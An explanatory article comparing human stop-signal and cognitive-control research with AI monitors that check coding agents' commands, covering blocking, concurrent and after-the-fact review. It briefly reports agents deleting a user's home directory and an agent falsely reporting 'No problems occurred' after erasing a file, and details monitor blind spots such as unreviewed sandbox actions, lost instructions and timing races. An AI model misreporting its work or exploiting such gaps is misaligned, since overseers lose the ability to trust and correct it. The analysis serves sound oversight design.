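# When slow monitors fail to override fast policies in people and in AI systems

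## What does it mean for a slow monitor to override a fast policy?

Many AI systems that act on their own have a policy, which chooses actions, and a monitor, which judges them. The monitor overrides the policy when it stops or replaces an action. A monitor may be a program, a second AI model or a person. It tends to lag behind the policy, if only because it can't judge an action until the policy has chosen one. People are somewhat similar, in that slower control processes sometimes have to catch a strong first response and hold it back. Psychologists have run experiments since the 1930s on when this succeeds and when it fails. Those experiments suggest where AI monitors might fail too, provided researchers can tell which human failures come from how the parts are arranged and which come from having a human brain.

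### A command that deletes files

Coding agents are language models that write code and run commands on a user's computer. Suppose a user asks one to delete some temporary files, and the agent writes the command `rm -rf "$WORK_DIR"`. This deletes the folder that the variable `WORK_DIR` refers to and everything in it, without asking for confirmation or moving anything to a recycle bin, even if the variable refers to the wrong folder.

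Something similar happened to users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the summer of 2026. In a statement that Willison (2026) reprinted, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained that the model had tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's files, and had then deleted `$HOME` itself by mistake. Most of these deletions happened in sessions that ran without a sandbox (a walled-off part of the machine where an agent can do little harm) and without the second model that reviews risky commands.

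Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model, a classifier, examines a command before the computer runs it. According to the product's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but never the output of those commands. If a command would delete a folder whose name came only from such output, the classifier cannot check what would be deleted, so it blocks the command. The agent can then try again with the exact path written out, which the classifier can check.

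In auto mode, the agent is the policy, the classifier is the monitor and the block is an override. A fallback is a safe action or controller that takes over once the monitor has stopped the policy, and auto mode has two. The agent first looks for a safer route to the same goal. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

A monitor can err by letting a harmful action through (a miss) or by blocking a harmless one (a false alarm). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real commands in which the agent had gone beyond what its user allowed, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Because the sample of 52 is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The false alarms cause little disruption because the agent reconsiders after a block and usually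 finds another way. Without this fallback, every false alarm would end a session.

### Before, during and after the act

Auto mode's classifier and Auto-review, the reviewer in Codex, are both blocking monitors, which means an action must wait for their approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Auto-review's use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 720 reached outside the sandbox and went to the reviewer, which denied 7. After a denial, the agent continued by a safer path in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

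A blocking monitor can prevent a harm entirely because it gives its verdict before the action happens. But each check delays the command by a round trip to the monitor, so designers exempt whatever they consider harmless. The other 9,280 actions in OpenAI's snapshot stayed inside the sandbox and got no review, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model with hidden aims could act there without the reviewer seeing it. Claude Code likewise lets the agent edit most files in the user's project folder unchecked, because the user can inspect those edits later through version control, the software that records changes to a project.

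Blocking also helps little when nobody can foresee what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a case in which an agent runs `make`, a routine command for building a program, and a script deep in the chain of calls leaks and corrupts the user's private key. The user who approves `make` sees nothing wrong, and a second model that reads only the command could not detect the problem either.

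A concurrent monitor runs its check while the policy keeps acting. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents does this by default with "guardrails", which check what users send to an agent. Running the guardrail alongside the agent saves time, but OpenAI warns that the agent may already have used its tools when the guardrail trips. Developers can instead choose blocking, where the agent starts only after the check is finished. OpenAI recommends blocking when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and the parallel check when speed matters more. A concurrent monitor can cut a sequence of actions short, but it can't undo the actions already completed. It therefore helps more when harm builds up over many actions, as when an agent deletes ten thousand files one at a time, than when a single action does all the damage, as when an agent sends a disastrous email.

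After-the-fact monitors review actions once they are done. OpenAI runs one on its internal coding agents. According to the trade news site SecurityBrief, a model reviews the agent's reasoning and tool use within 30 minutes of the end of each session and passes suspicious cases to people. Such a monitor cannot prevent the action it reviews, but it can trigger a repair, if one is possible, and change what happens next time. Both require an accurate record of what happened. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* mentions an agent that reported "No problems occurred" right after it had erased a file.

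Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, draw a related distinction between control and oversight. Control acts beforehand or in real time to prevent failures. Oversight mostly happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs them or gives people incentives to avoid more. On this account, a blocking monitor is control and an after-the-fact monitor is oversight. A concurrent monitor involves both, because noticing a problem is oversight and stopping it is control.

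The conditions that Manheim and Homewood set for each type of oversight are more useful than the labels. Real-time supervision works only if a person understands what the system is doing and can step in before the harm occurs. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to step in, so engineers fix its limits in advance. When a language model changes complex software, the problem is understanding, since even the developers often cannot tell what a change will affect. Tests can check the code, but a person learns little by watching it appear. After-the-fact review depends on whether anyone can undo the action, and how soon. For example, a bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer if it catches the fraud in time.

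In practice, people combine several kinds of oversight. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the results. They settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

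### Holding back a strong first response

Psychologists use the term cognitive control for the processes that guide thought and action according to current goals, against habit or impulse when needed. These processes often have to work against a prepotent response, which is the response that comes first and most strongly because of habit, practice or a salient cue. Four laboratory tasks let researchers produce such responses on demand.

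In the **Stroop** task, which John Ridley Stroop published in 1935, people see colour words printed in another colour, such as RED in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. Reading is so well practised that "red" comes to mind first. People answer more slowly and make more errors than when the word and ink match.

In the **flanker** task, people respond to the letter or arrow in the middle of a row. When the symbols on either side indicate the opposite response, they are slower and make more mistakes, even though they know exactly where to look.

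In a **go/no-go** task, people must press a key for nearly every stimulus but not for a rare one. Frequent pressing becomes the dominant response, and experimenters count how often people press when they shouldn't.

In the **stop-signal** task, people respond quickly to each stimulus, but on a minority of trials a tone a fraction of a second later signals them to cancel the response already under way. Experimenters vary the delay of the tone and use a model in which a "go" process races a "stop" process to estimate the stop latency, the time from when a reason to stop appears until the action stops. In this task, the estimate is called the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT).

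The four tasks differ in what they measure. Stroop and flanker require people to replace a wrong response with a right one, whereas the other two only require them to withhold a response. The stop-signal task is the only one in which the reason to stop appears after the response has begun. In all four, people can move before any control process has checked the movement, although they may choose to wait. Human control in these tasks is therefore much more like a concurrent monitor than a blocking one, and a finding about late stops should not be assumed to apply to a classifier that a command must pass before it runs.

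### A supervisor over routines

The psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice gave an early account of a monitor over routines in a paper that circulated from 1980 and was published in 1986. They proposed that most action relies on schemas, which are learned routines such as those for making tea or changing gear. Something in the surroundings triggers a schema. Schemas that need the same hands or eyes inhibit one another, and the most active one takes effect. This contest, which they called "contention scheduling", needs no supervision. A separate *supervisory attentional system* intervenes when routine is not enough: in planning, correcting errors, carrying out new or poorly learned sequences, performing dangerous or difficult acts, and resisting a strong habit or temptation.

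The supervisor adds activation to some schemas and inhibition to others, but it cannot veto any of them. The schemas then compete as before, so a habit with a strong enough trigger can still win while the supervisor is acting. The supervisor can also be occupied with something else, as in William James's 1890 example of absent-minded people who went up to dress for dinner and ended up in bed. By contrast, when the classifier in Claude Code blocks a command, the command does not run, however strongly the agent's training favours it.

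Studies of brain damage give the theory some support. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023) summarises evidence that people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fall back on frequent actions and neglect what someone has just told them to do. In one of the studies it discusses, patients trying to reach a new place often headed for a familiar one. Frequent reminders of the goal helped, but a warning that carried no information did not, which suggests that these patients were alert enough but had lost track of the goal.

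Auto mode has a similar weakness. If a user tells the agent not to publish its changes, the classifier finds that instruction by re-reading the conversation at every check, so it can lose the instruction when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule outside the conversation.

### Two types of thinking

Dual-process theory extends this account from action to reasoning and judgement. It distinguishes fast, relatively automatic Type 1 processing from slower Type 2 processing, which is limited in capacity. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularised them as System 1 and System 2.

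Those names can be misleading, because the two types are families of processes, not two literal systems in the brain. *PsychoAgent* (Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues, 2026) gives this standard caution. Recognising a face, reading a word and braking at a red light are all fast, but it would be odd if one mechanism did all three. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, two of the theory's best-known defenders, came to prefer "types" to "systems" for much the same reason.

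Moskovitz and colleagues think there is more unity than this suggests, and they built a model to show it. The model has two neural networks of the same size with the same input. Training pushes one of them, the reference policy π₀, towards simplicity. The other produces the full policy π, which decides the action and pays a price for departing from π₀. Together they maximise

E_π[R] − λ [ L(π₀) + L(π | π₀) ]

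where E_π[R] is the expected reward, L(π₀) is the complexity of the simple policy in bits, L(π | π₀) measures how far the full policy departs from it, and λ sets how much simplicity counts. After training on the Stroop task, the simple network ignored both the instruction and the ink and just read the word. The full network departed from it most when word and ink disagreed and the task was to name the ink, and the model's reaction times followed the human pattern. In a navigation task, once the researchers had disabled the full network, the model headed for its most frequent destination whatever the cue.

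The model's designers gave it two networks, so it is not evidence that the brain has two. It does make it credible that habit and override can both serve a single aim, earning reward while keeping behaviour simple. The dispute matters less for AI monitors, because Claude Code makes two separate model calls and an engineer can switch one of them off. The comparison with people requires only that, in both cases, something fast chooses and something slower checks.

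In "Thinking Fast and Slow in AI" (2021), Grady Booch and colleagues proposed using Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking to guide the design of AI systems. In the architectures that grew out of this work, fast solvers answer from past experience, and a separate module decides whether the answer is good enough or a slower solver should take over.

A different proposal for making language-model agents safer is to have an agent's plans reviewed before it uses a tool or changes its own goals or memory. A fresh copy of the model can do the review, with more scrutiny when the stakes are higher. Developers also have commercial reasons to build this, since the same review catches expensive mistakes. Auto-review and auto mode come close to this proposal. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the classifier so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision.

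### Which human failures should carry over

A human failure plausibly carries over to an AI monitor if its cause is structural, meaning that any system with the same arrangement of parts would fail the same way. A failure that depends on human bodies or brains does not carry over.

Delay is a clear structural cause of failed overrides. When the tone in a stop-signal task comes too late, the person presses the key anyway. Nerves and muscles determine how late is too late, but the failure can occur in any system where stopping takes time and the action does not wait. A guardrail that runs in parallel with an agent meets both conditions, and OpenAI's warning about tools that have already run describes the same failure. Faster hardware shortens the check, but it also lets the agent do more in the meantime. A blocking monitor removes this cause by making the action wait, so even a structural failure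 carries over only to systems that share the structure.

One biological cause of failure is the fatigue of someone who has clicked "approve" all afternoon. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

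Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had none of their own files at stake, so careful owners might well do better than 13.6%. These limitations affect that figure more than the decline. It is harder to tell whether tiredness explains the whole decline. The testers may also have reasonably learned that the requests were almost always harmless. An AI monitor that adjusted its estimate of risk to recent requests could get worse in the same way without getting tired.

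## When does a stop command arrive too late?

The stop-signal task is suited to studying late overrides because the experimenter controls exactly when the signal to stop appears. *The Stop-Signal Paradigm* (Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan, 2018) reports that in the first such experiment, published by Margaret Vince in 1948, participants could not hold back a response if the stop signal came more than 50 milliseconds after the signal to respond. In a 1966 experiment by Lappin and Eriksen, people kept their failure rate steady even when the stop signal came later, by slowing their responses. Whether a stop signal comes too late therefore depends on how soon the person would otherwise have responded.

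### A race between going and stopping

Logan and Cowan (1984), in *On the ability to inhibit thought and action*, worked out the race between going and stopping mathematically. The go process begins when the stimulus appears, and the stop process begins when the stop signal does. If the stop process finishes first, the person withholds the response. If the go process finishes first, the response escapes. In symbols, a response escapes when

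T_go < t_d + T_stop

where T_go is the time the go process takes, t_d is the stop-signal delay (the time from the stimulus to the stop signal) and T_stop is the stop latency.

Go times vary a good deal from one trial to the next. If the stop latency is always the same, the share of responses that escape is simply the share of go times shorter than t_d + T_stop:

P(escape) = F_go(t_d + T_stop)

Here F_go(x) is the proportion of ordinary responses, on trials without a stop signal, that take less than x.

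Suppose someone's go times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 450 ms and a standard deviation of 100 ms, and their stop latency is 250 ms. If the stop signal comes 100 ms after the go signal, the stop process finishes at 350 ms, one standard deviation below the mean go time. About 16% of go times are shorter than that, so about 16% of responses happen despite the stop signal. The other rows are calculated the same way.

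| Stop-signal delay | Stop process finishes | Responses that escape | Average time of escaped responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 350 ms | 16% | 298 ms |
| 200 ms | 450 ms | 50% | 370 ms |
| 300 ms | 550 ms | 84% | 421 ms |

The last column gives a testable prediction. Responses made despite a stop signal should be faster on average than ordinary responses, because only fast responses finish before the stop process does. They should be fastest when the signal comes early, since only the very fastest responses can then finish in time.

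In the formula, giving the stop signal 50 ms earlier has the same effect as stopping 50 ms faster or responding 50 ms more slowly. At a signal delay of 200 ms, half of the responses occur despite the signal, and any one of these changes would reduce that to 31%. A high rate of failed stops therefore doesn't show that someone is bad at stopping, because they may just be quick to respond.

Stop latencies vary too, and the full model allows for it:

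P(escape) = ∫ f_go(t) [1 − F_stop(t − t_d)] dt

The formula multiplies the probability of each possible go time t by the chance that the stop process is still running at t, then adds up the results. If the stop latency in the example has a standard deviation of 50 ms, about 19% of responses escape at the shortest delay instead of 16%. An override that is fast enough on average can still arrive too late in some cases where a less variable one would arrive in time.

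### How to time a response that never happens

A successful stop produces no keypress, so researchers can't time it directly. They infer the stop latency from response times on ordinary trials and the proportion of stop trials on which the person responds anyway. They usually start with a tracking procedure, in which the computer lengthens the delay between the go and stop signals by 50 ms after each successful stop and shortens it by 50 ms after each failure. The delay settles around the value at which the person fails half the time. At that point, the average go time equals the average delay plus the stop latency. In the example, the average go time is 450 ms and the delay settles at 200 ms, so the stop latency is 450 − 200 = 250 ms.

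Subtracting averages is easy, but a few very slow responses distort the result, and so does a person slowing down over the session. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) recommends the integration method instead. If someone fails on 45% of stop trials, the stop process must finish at about the time when 45% of ordinary responses are complete. With 200 ordinary trials, that is the time of the 90th fastest response, counting trials with no response as the slowest. Subtracting the average delay from that time gives the SSRT. For the person in the example, the 90th fastest response would take about 437 ms and the average delay would be about 187 ms, which again leaves 250 ms.

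The guide recommends using at least 50 stop trials to compare groups, and making no estimate for a person who fails to stop on fewer than 25% or more than 75% of them. People who wait for the stop signal change the task into one where they check before they act. To discourage this, the guide advises experimenters to make stop signals rare and to tell participants that the signal will come later if they slow down.

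### When the stop signal changes the response

Researchers base the estimate on go times from trials without a stop signal, because nobody can observe how long the go process would have taken on a trial where the person stopped. This is valid only if the signal leaves the go process unchanged, an assumption called context independence. The standard model also assumes stochastic independence, which means that the go process's duration on a given trial is statistically unrelated to the stop process's duration on that trial.

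*Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks* (Bissett, Jones and colleagues, 2021) tested the first assumption on 860,568 trials from 675 people in 25 experimental conditions. The researchers compared each failed stop with the ordinary response just before it, to remove the effect of slow drifts in speed over a session. The model predicts that failed stops will be faster than ordinary responses, especially at short delays. At delays below 200 ms, however, failed stops were slower on average, a result that no version of the independent race can produce.

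Bissett and colleagues found a statistically clear violation when they analysed all 25 conditions together, but in only 6 of the conditions taken singly, because failed stops at short delays are rare. The violation appeared with sounds and with visual signals, and in both fast and slow responders. Short delays are hard to avoid, and 53% of stop trials in these data had delays of 200 ms or less. Excluding delays below 200 ms shortened the estimated SSRT in 24 of the 25 conditions.

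Estimates of how quickly people stop are least trustworthy when the stop signal comes after a short delay, and this can change a study's conclusion. In one dataset, people seemed to stop faster when stop signals were more frequent, as if expecting a signal had prepared them to stop. But the effect appeared only in people whose delays were mostly short.

Bissett and colleagues consider two kinds of explanation for why a stop signal would slow a response without cancelling it. Two signals in quick succession may interfere with each other, perhaps because they compete for the same limited processing, in which case the problem is confined to short delays. Or the stop process may sometimes be too weak to cancel the response. Weak stopping could occur at any delay but would be most visible at short ones, where it has longer to act, so discarding the short delays would hide the problem without solving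 it. Trigger failures, in which the stop process never starts, cannot be the whole explanation, because they would leave failed stops as fast as ordinary responses.

Colonius, Jahansa and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm*, showed mathematically that the second assumption could be wrong instead. If a lapse of attention slowed the go process a little and the stop process a lot, slow responses would escape being stopped along with fast ones, and failed stops could be slower than average even if the signal never affected the go process. They think the two explanations are hard to tell apart without further information.

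Another challenge to the race model is easier to answer. In *Inseparability of Go and Stop in Inhibitory Control*, Ma and Yu (2016) argue that people continually weigh the evidence about both signals and decide from moment to moment whether to respond or wait, rather than running separate go and stop processes. They had 20 people judge the direction of moving dots and varied the difficulty. They report that harder judgements led to slower responses and fewer failed stops, and that stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) also changed, though the paper's abstract and introduction disagree about the direction. But the race model allows the difficulty of one task to affect the speed of the other. As Matzke and colleagues point out, it requires only that the stop signal not affect the go process and that the two processes' finishing times be unrelated within a trial.

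It is also unclear how the brain could run an independent race, since the neurons involved in going and stopping inhibit one another. Boucher, Palmeri and colleagues (2007) showed in *Inhibitory control in mind and brain* that a simple network of competing units can behave almost as if the race were independent. This can happen when the two processes interact strongly but only briefly, near the end of the stop latency.

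The independent race model seems to hold best when stopping requires little thought. Verbruggen and Logan (2015) suggest in *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* that a single, unambiguous stop signal works almost like a trigger for a prepared reflex. When people must first work out whether a signal means stop, that decision interferes with the response under way. Data from Bissett and colleagues weakly support this. Failed stops were 69 ms slower than ordinary responses when people had to stop only certain responses, and 36 ms slower when they had to stop all responses.

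The race model may also fit less well when the go task is difficult. It predicts that failed stops will be faster than ordinary responses. In *The Difficulty in Numerical Computation Impacts Motor Decisions in a Stop‐Signal Task* (2026), they were 62 ms faster for the easiest number comparisons but only 21 ms faster for the hardest, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

### Most of the stop latency is sensing and moving

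Stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) includes the time it takes for the eye or ear to register the signal, for the brain to respond, and for that response to reach the muscles of the hand. A long SSRT may therefore not reflect weak self-control, though psychologists have often read it that way.

An experiment at Cardiff University with 37 people estimated how much of this time is spent on signal transmission. Participants responded to a dot by pressing a button or looking towards it. On some trials a second dot appeared, and its colour indicated whether to stop or carry on. The researchers then compared the response times of failed stops with those of ordinary responses. The two sets of times match at first, because the fastest responses happen before the signal can affect them. The time from the stop signal to the point where they diverge gives the shortest time a signal can take to travel from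 the eye to the hand.

For button presses, this delay averaged 192 ms out of a stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) of 266 ms, and differences in the delay between people accounted for 40% of the differences in their SSRTs. For eye movements, the delay was 60 ms out of an SSRT of 174 ms and accounted for 7% of the differences.

Ignoring sensory and motor delay can reverse a conclusion. People stopped their eyes 92 ms faster than their hands as measured by stop-signal reaction time (SSRT), but 37 ms slower once the researchers subtracted that delay. In an earlier experiment by the same group, a dim stop signal lengthened SSRT by 29 ms compared with a bright one, and 18 ms of that increase was sensory and motor delay. Someone with slow hands or poor eyesight could easily look impulsive on this measure. The time left after the subtraction doesn't purely measure control either, because SSRT also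 rises when people make fewer attempts to stop.

SSRT also agrees poorly with other tests of control. In data from Hedge and colleagues (2018), SSRT shared 27% of its variance with errors on the go/no-go task, and less than 2% with any measure from the Stroop or flanker tasks. The overlap should be larger if all four tasks depended on one general ability to override responses. However, some of the weakness may be due to noise. Weber, Kemp and Hinder (2026), in *Has stopping stopped making sense?*, cite a recent study in which people's SSRTs changed considerably between sessions, and an unreliable measure cannot correlate strongly with other measures. The estimates were consistent within one session, so SSRT is still useful for comparing conditions.

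The race model has held up better than the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) that psychologists estimate from it. As the model predicts, people fail to stop more often when the stop signal comes later and when they respond faster, and except at the shortest delays, their failed stops are mostly fast responses. But the evidence undermines the practice of treating SSRT as the speed of a single stopping process that is the same across tasks and stable within a person.

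### The point of no return

A stop command arrives too late if the response has already passed the point of no return. *Looking before you leap*, a theory of how motivation affects control, divides a response into an early part that the person can still stop and a final "ballistic" part that must run to completion. Matzke and colleagues leave the ballistic part out of their equations because experiments suggest that it is very short and comes very late in the response.

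Muscle recordings show that people can sometimes stop a button press even after the muscle that presses the button has begun to contract. The muscle then relaxes before the button moves. Weber and colleagues report that in healthy young adults this relaxation typically begins about 160 ms after the stop signal. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* found a similar pattern in the force that people applied to a sensor. The force sometimes began to change as if for a movement, but a movement followed only if the force crossed a threshold.

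Other experiments seem to put the point of no return much earlier. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes one by Schultze-Kraft and colleagues, in which a computer monitored people's brain activity as they prepared to move voluntarily. People could still cancel a movement after the preparation was detectable in their brain activity, but not if the stop signal came less than about 200 ms before the movement. *Probing for Intentions* notes that Matsuhashi and Hallett had previously put the limit at about 130 ms.

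These figures and the muscle recordings are compatible because they measure different deadlines. The 200 ms figure marks the last moment at which a stop signal can arrive in time, and much of that interval is probably stop latency, the time the person needs to perceive the signal and act on it. The muscle recordings show how long the movement itself can still be stopped. For any override, the warning must arrive before the point of no return by at least the stop latency.

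*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* concludes that a machine should not start critical actions as soon as it detects a person's intention to move. Acting early could save a fraction of a second, but the person would lose the chance to reconsider. Software that launches an agent's command before a check has finished makes the same trade.

In people, the point of no return varies from trial to trial, and it may be impossible to tell on a given trial whether it has passed. Software engineers often know exactly when it comes, such as when a mail server accepts an email. They can sometimes move it, for instance by holding outgoing mail for a minute.

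### A race between an agent and its monitor

The race formula also fits a concurrent monitor, since there too an action goes ahead unless a stop arrives first.

In this example with invented numbers, an agent takes one action every 4 seconds, and each takes effect at once. The monitor needs 10 seconds after an action to reach a verdict and stop the agent. If the agent does something harmful at time zero, it acts again at 4 and 8 seconds before the stop arrives at 10. The stop prevents the action due at 12 seconds, but it is too late to prevent the harmful action or the two that followed.

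A faster monitor would reduce only the number of actions that follow the harmful one. That number depends on the ratio of the two speeds. If new hardware makes both the agent and the monitor twice as fast, the agent acts every 2 seconds, the stop arrives after 5, and two further actions still get through. If only the agent speeds up, to one action every 3 seconds, the stop still takes 10 seconds and three get through. A monitor that was adequate for last year's agent can therefore be too slow for a faster one, even if the monitor itself hasn't changed.

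Real agents act at irregular intervals, which the race formula can also handle. Suppose the gaps between actions average 4 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1 second, and vary independently. The action due at 12 seconds has about a 12% chance of happening before the stop, and the one due at 8 seconds has about an 8% chance of being prevented. A developer who tests the system a few times and counts two extra actions each time could easily conclude, wrongly, that two is the maximum.

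A blocking monitor removes the race, but each step then takes 14 seconds instead of 4, so a task of 100 actions takes more than 23 minutes instead of less than 7. The average delay is much shorter if only the riskier actions have to wait. If that share matched the share sent to review in OpenAI's snapshot, 720 in 10,000, the average step would take about 4.7 seconds.

The independence assumptions matter for machines too, though engineers can test them directly. If the monitor and the agent share processors, running the monitor may slow the agent down, which would violate context independence but help safety. A link between their finishing times is more worrying. Both are slow on a long change to a program, which the agent has to write and the monitor has to read. But some actions take the agent little time to issue and the monitor a long time to judge. A monitor that traced every script behind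 a `make` command would finish long after the damage was done. A test that used only typical actions would overestimate how well the monitor handles such cases.

### Why a faster judge may not help much

When a monitor is too slow, the obvious remedy is a smaller, faster model to do the judging. Whether this helps depends on where the time goes. A machine's stop latency has three parts, which correspond roughly to perceiving, deciding and moving in a person:

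- **Input** is the time until the monitor has the evidence it needs. The system must record the action, send the record and perhaps wait for a batch to fill.
- **Judgement** is the time the monitor takes to reach a verdict.
- **Delivery** is the time from the verdict until the agent has actually stopped. Some programs look for a stop command only between steps, and a command that is already running may need a separate instruction to end it.

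Suppose the 10 seconds in the illustration consist of 5 seconds for input, 3 for judgement and 2 for delivery. A judge that is twice as fast would shorten the total to 8.5 seconds, and the same two further actions would get through. Even an instant judge would leave a delay of 7 seconds, long enough for one further action. In the Cardiff figures for button presses, sensing and moving likewise take up most of the time, 192 of 266 ms, so deciding twice as fast would cut a person's SSRT by only about 14%.

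A faster judge may make more mistakes while saving very little time. Sending each record immediately, instead of in batches, may save more time without affecting the verdict, and it makes the latency steadier. If the system sends its records every 10 seconds, the record of an action waits up to 10 seconds before the monitor receives it. Judgement and delivery take another 5 seconds, so the total delay ranges from 5 to 15 seconds, and between one and three further actions get through, depending on when in the cycle the harmful one happened.

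Psychologists have to infer this timing from the stops that failed, but engineers can log when the agent acted, when the monitor received the record, when it reached a verdict and when the agent stopped. The stop time is easy to leave out because a log that ends with the verdict looks complete, even though the agent may still be working.

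## Why do some stop commands never start?

Researchers often find that people respond even when the stop signal comes very early. If stops failed only by being late, these failures would be rare. In the earlier example, where go times averaged 450 ms and the stop latency was 250 ms, only about 2% of responses would be fast enough to escape a stop signal that came together with the go signal. Verbruggen and colleagues take the failures as a sign that the stop process sometimes never starts, which psychologists call a trigger failure.

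According to *Two types of response inhibition failures in humans* (2026), in the dominant model, stops fail because the stopping process is too slow to intercept the movement. Trigger failures need a different explanation, and also a different remedy, because speeding up the process doesn't help when it never starts.

### Adding trigger failures to the race

Suppose the stop process fails to start on a share p of stop trials, whatever the delay. The person responds on all of those trials. On the others, going and stopping race as before, so

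P(escape) = p + (1 − p) × F_go(t_d + T_stop)

With a trigger-failure rate of 10%, the share of responses that escape at a delay of 100 ms rises from 16% to about 24% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.16).

| Stop-signal delay | Escapes without trigger failures | Escapes with 10% trigger failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 2% | 12% |
| 100 ms | 16% | 24% |
| 200 ms | 50% | 55% |
| 300 ms | 84% | 86% |

Trigger failures matter most when the signal comes early. At 300 ms, most of the responses would have escaped anyway.

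Faster stopping cannot eliminate escapes. If the person's stop latency fell from 250 to 125 ms, escapes at a delay of 100 ms would drop from 24% to 11%, but no further gain in speed could bring them below 10%. Halving the trigger-failure rate instead would leave escapes at 20%, so halving the latency helps more at this delay. At zero delay, halving the trigger-failure rate helps more, reducing escapes from 12% to 7%, whereas halving the latency reduces them to 10%.

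### Estimating how often stopping fails to start

Researchers can measure trigger failures by giving many early stop signals and seeing where the error rate levels off. With a trigger-failure rate of 15%, the error rate levels off near 15% instead of near zero. This method needs many trials, however, and the usual tracking procedure produces few early signals because it settles on the delay at which people fail to stop half the time.

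Matzke, Love and Heathcote (2016), in *A Bayesian approach for estimating the probability of trigger failures*, use all the trials instead. Their model treats failed stops as a mixture of trigger failures and lost races. For a given delay, the probability density of a response escaping at time t is

p × f_go(t) + (1 − p) × f_go(t) × [1 − F_stop(t − t_d)]

In the mixture, a late stop lets through mainly fast responses, while a trigger failure lets through responses of any speed. So if someone often responds slowly on trials where the stop process had plenty of time to win, the estimate of p goes up. The Bayesian method starts by treating all values of p as about equally likely and narrows the range as the data come in. One version estimates a whole group together and pulls extreme individual estimates towards the group average, which helps when each person has completed few trials.

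The model recovered the correct trigger-failure rates from data simulated with true rates of 10% and 20%. Matzke and colleagues then applied it to healthy volunteers from two earlier studies. The typical trigger-failure rate was 7% among 13 people with 224 stop trials each, and 10% among 30 people with 96 each. The study of 30 people had used fixed delays, including very early ones, which let the researchers check the estimates against the raw error rates. For about a third of the participants, error rates levelled off close to the model's estimate. The rest showed no clear levelling off, so their estimates depend more on the model's assumptions.

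One of those assumptions is that go and stop times follow distributions of a particular shape. Colonius, Diederich and Jahansa (2026) point out in *Modeling trigger failures in the stop signal task* that all previous estimates relied on this assumption. They propose a statistical test for whether trigger failures occur and a more general way to estimate how often they do.

More direct evidence comes from two online experiments in which people moved a mouse cursor to a target instead of pressing a key. The movement took about 400 ms, so people nearly always had time to halt it partway if the signal came early. When the cursor went all the way to the target despite the signal, the researchers counted a trigger failure. These counts agreed well with the model's estimates for groups and for individuals. However, the researchers excluded 35 of the 92 participants, mostly for poor performance on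 the task, and those people may well have had more lapses.

### When a failure to start looks like slowness

The standard methods for estimating stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) assume that the stop process always starts, so they count trigger failures as slowness. In the example, with 10% trigger failures, the tracking procedure would settle at a delay of about 186 ms instead of 200 ms. The estimated SSRT would then be 264 ms, although the true value is still 250 ms.

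This can distort comparisons between groups. *Failures of cognitive control or attention?* reports that people with schizophrenia had trigger failures on almost 17.5% of stop trials, against about 8.5% for healthy controls. The patients still seemed to stop more slowly, but allowing for trigger failures reduced the difference in SSRT between the groups from 31 to 25 ms in one dataset and from 70 to 40 ms in another.

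The effect on healthy people can be just as large. Skippen, Fulham and colleagues (2020), in *Reconsidering electrophysiological markers of response inhibition in light of trigger failures*, tested 156 young adults and found that SSRT was about 65 ms shorter under a model that included trigger failures. Their model also allowed for missed go signals and wrong choices, so trigger failures may not account for the whole difference. In an earlier study by the same group, more impulsive people had longer SSRTs by the standard method, but under the fuller model impulsivity was associated with trigger failures and no longer with SSRT.

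### Attention and the stop signal

Before people can begin to stop an action, they have to perceive the stop signal, recognise what it means and turn it into a command. A weak signal makes this harder. Haque (2026), in *The Salience of the Stop Signal Affects Triggering and Latency*, applied a Bayesian model to data from people and monkeys. In both species, a more salient stop signal led to faster stopping and fewer trigger failures, in which the stopping process never starts. Some of the slower stopping that other experiments attribute to dim signals may therefore come from these failures.

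A clear signal can still fail if the person is thinking about something else. *Self-reported mind wandering reflects executive control and selective attention* cites some estimates that people's minds wander for up to 30–50% of their waking hours, and they are more likely to miss targets when this happens. *Mind Wandering Impedes Response Inhibition* describes an experiment that tested whether mind wandering in healthy adults impairs the start of the stop process or what follows. During mind wandering, both the stop latency and the share of trials with trigger failures went up. The increase in trigger failures explained 67% of the variance in the increase in latency, so latency tended to rise most where trigger failures did.

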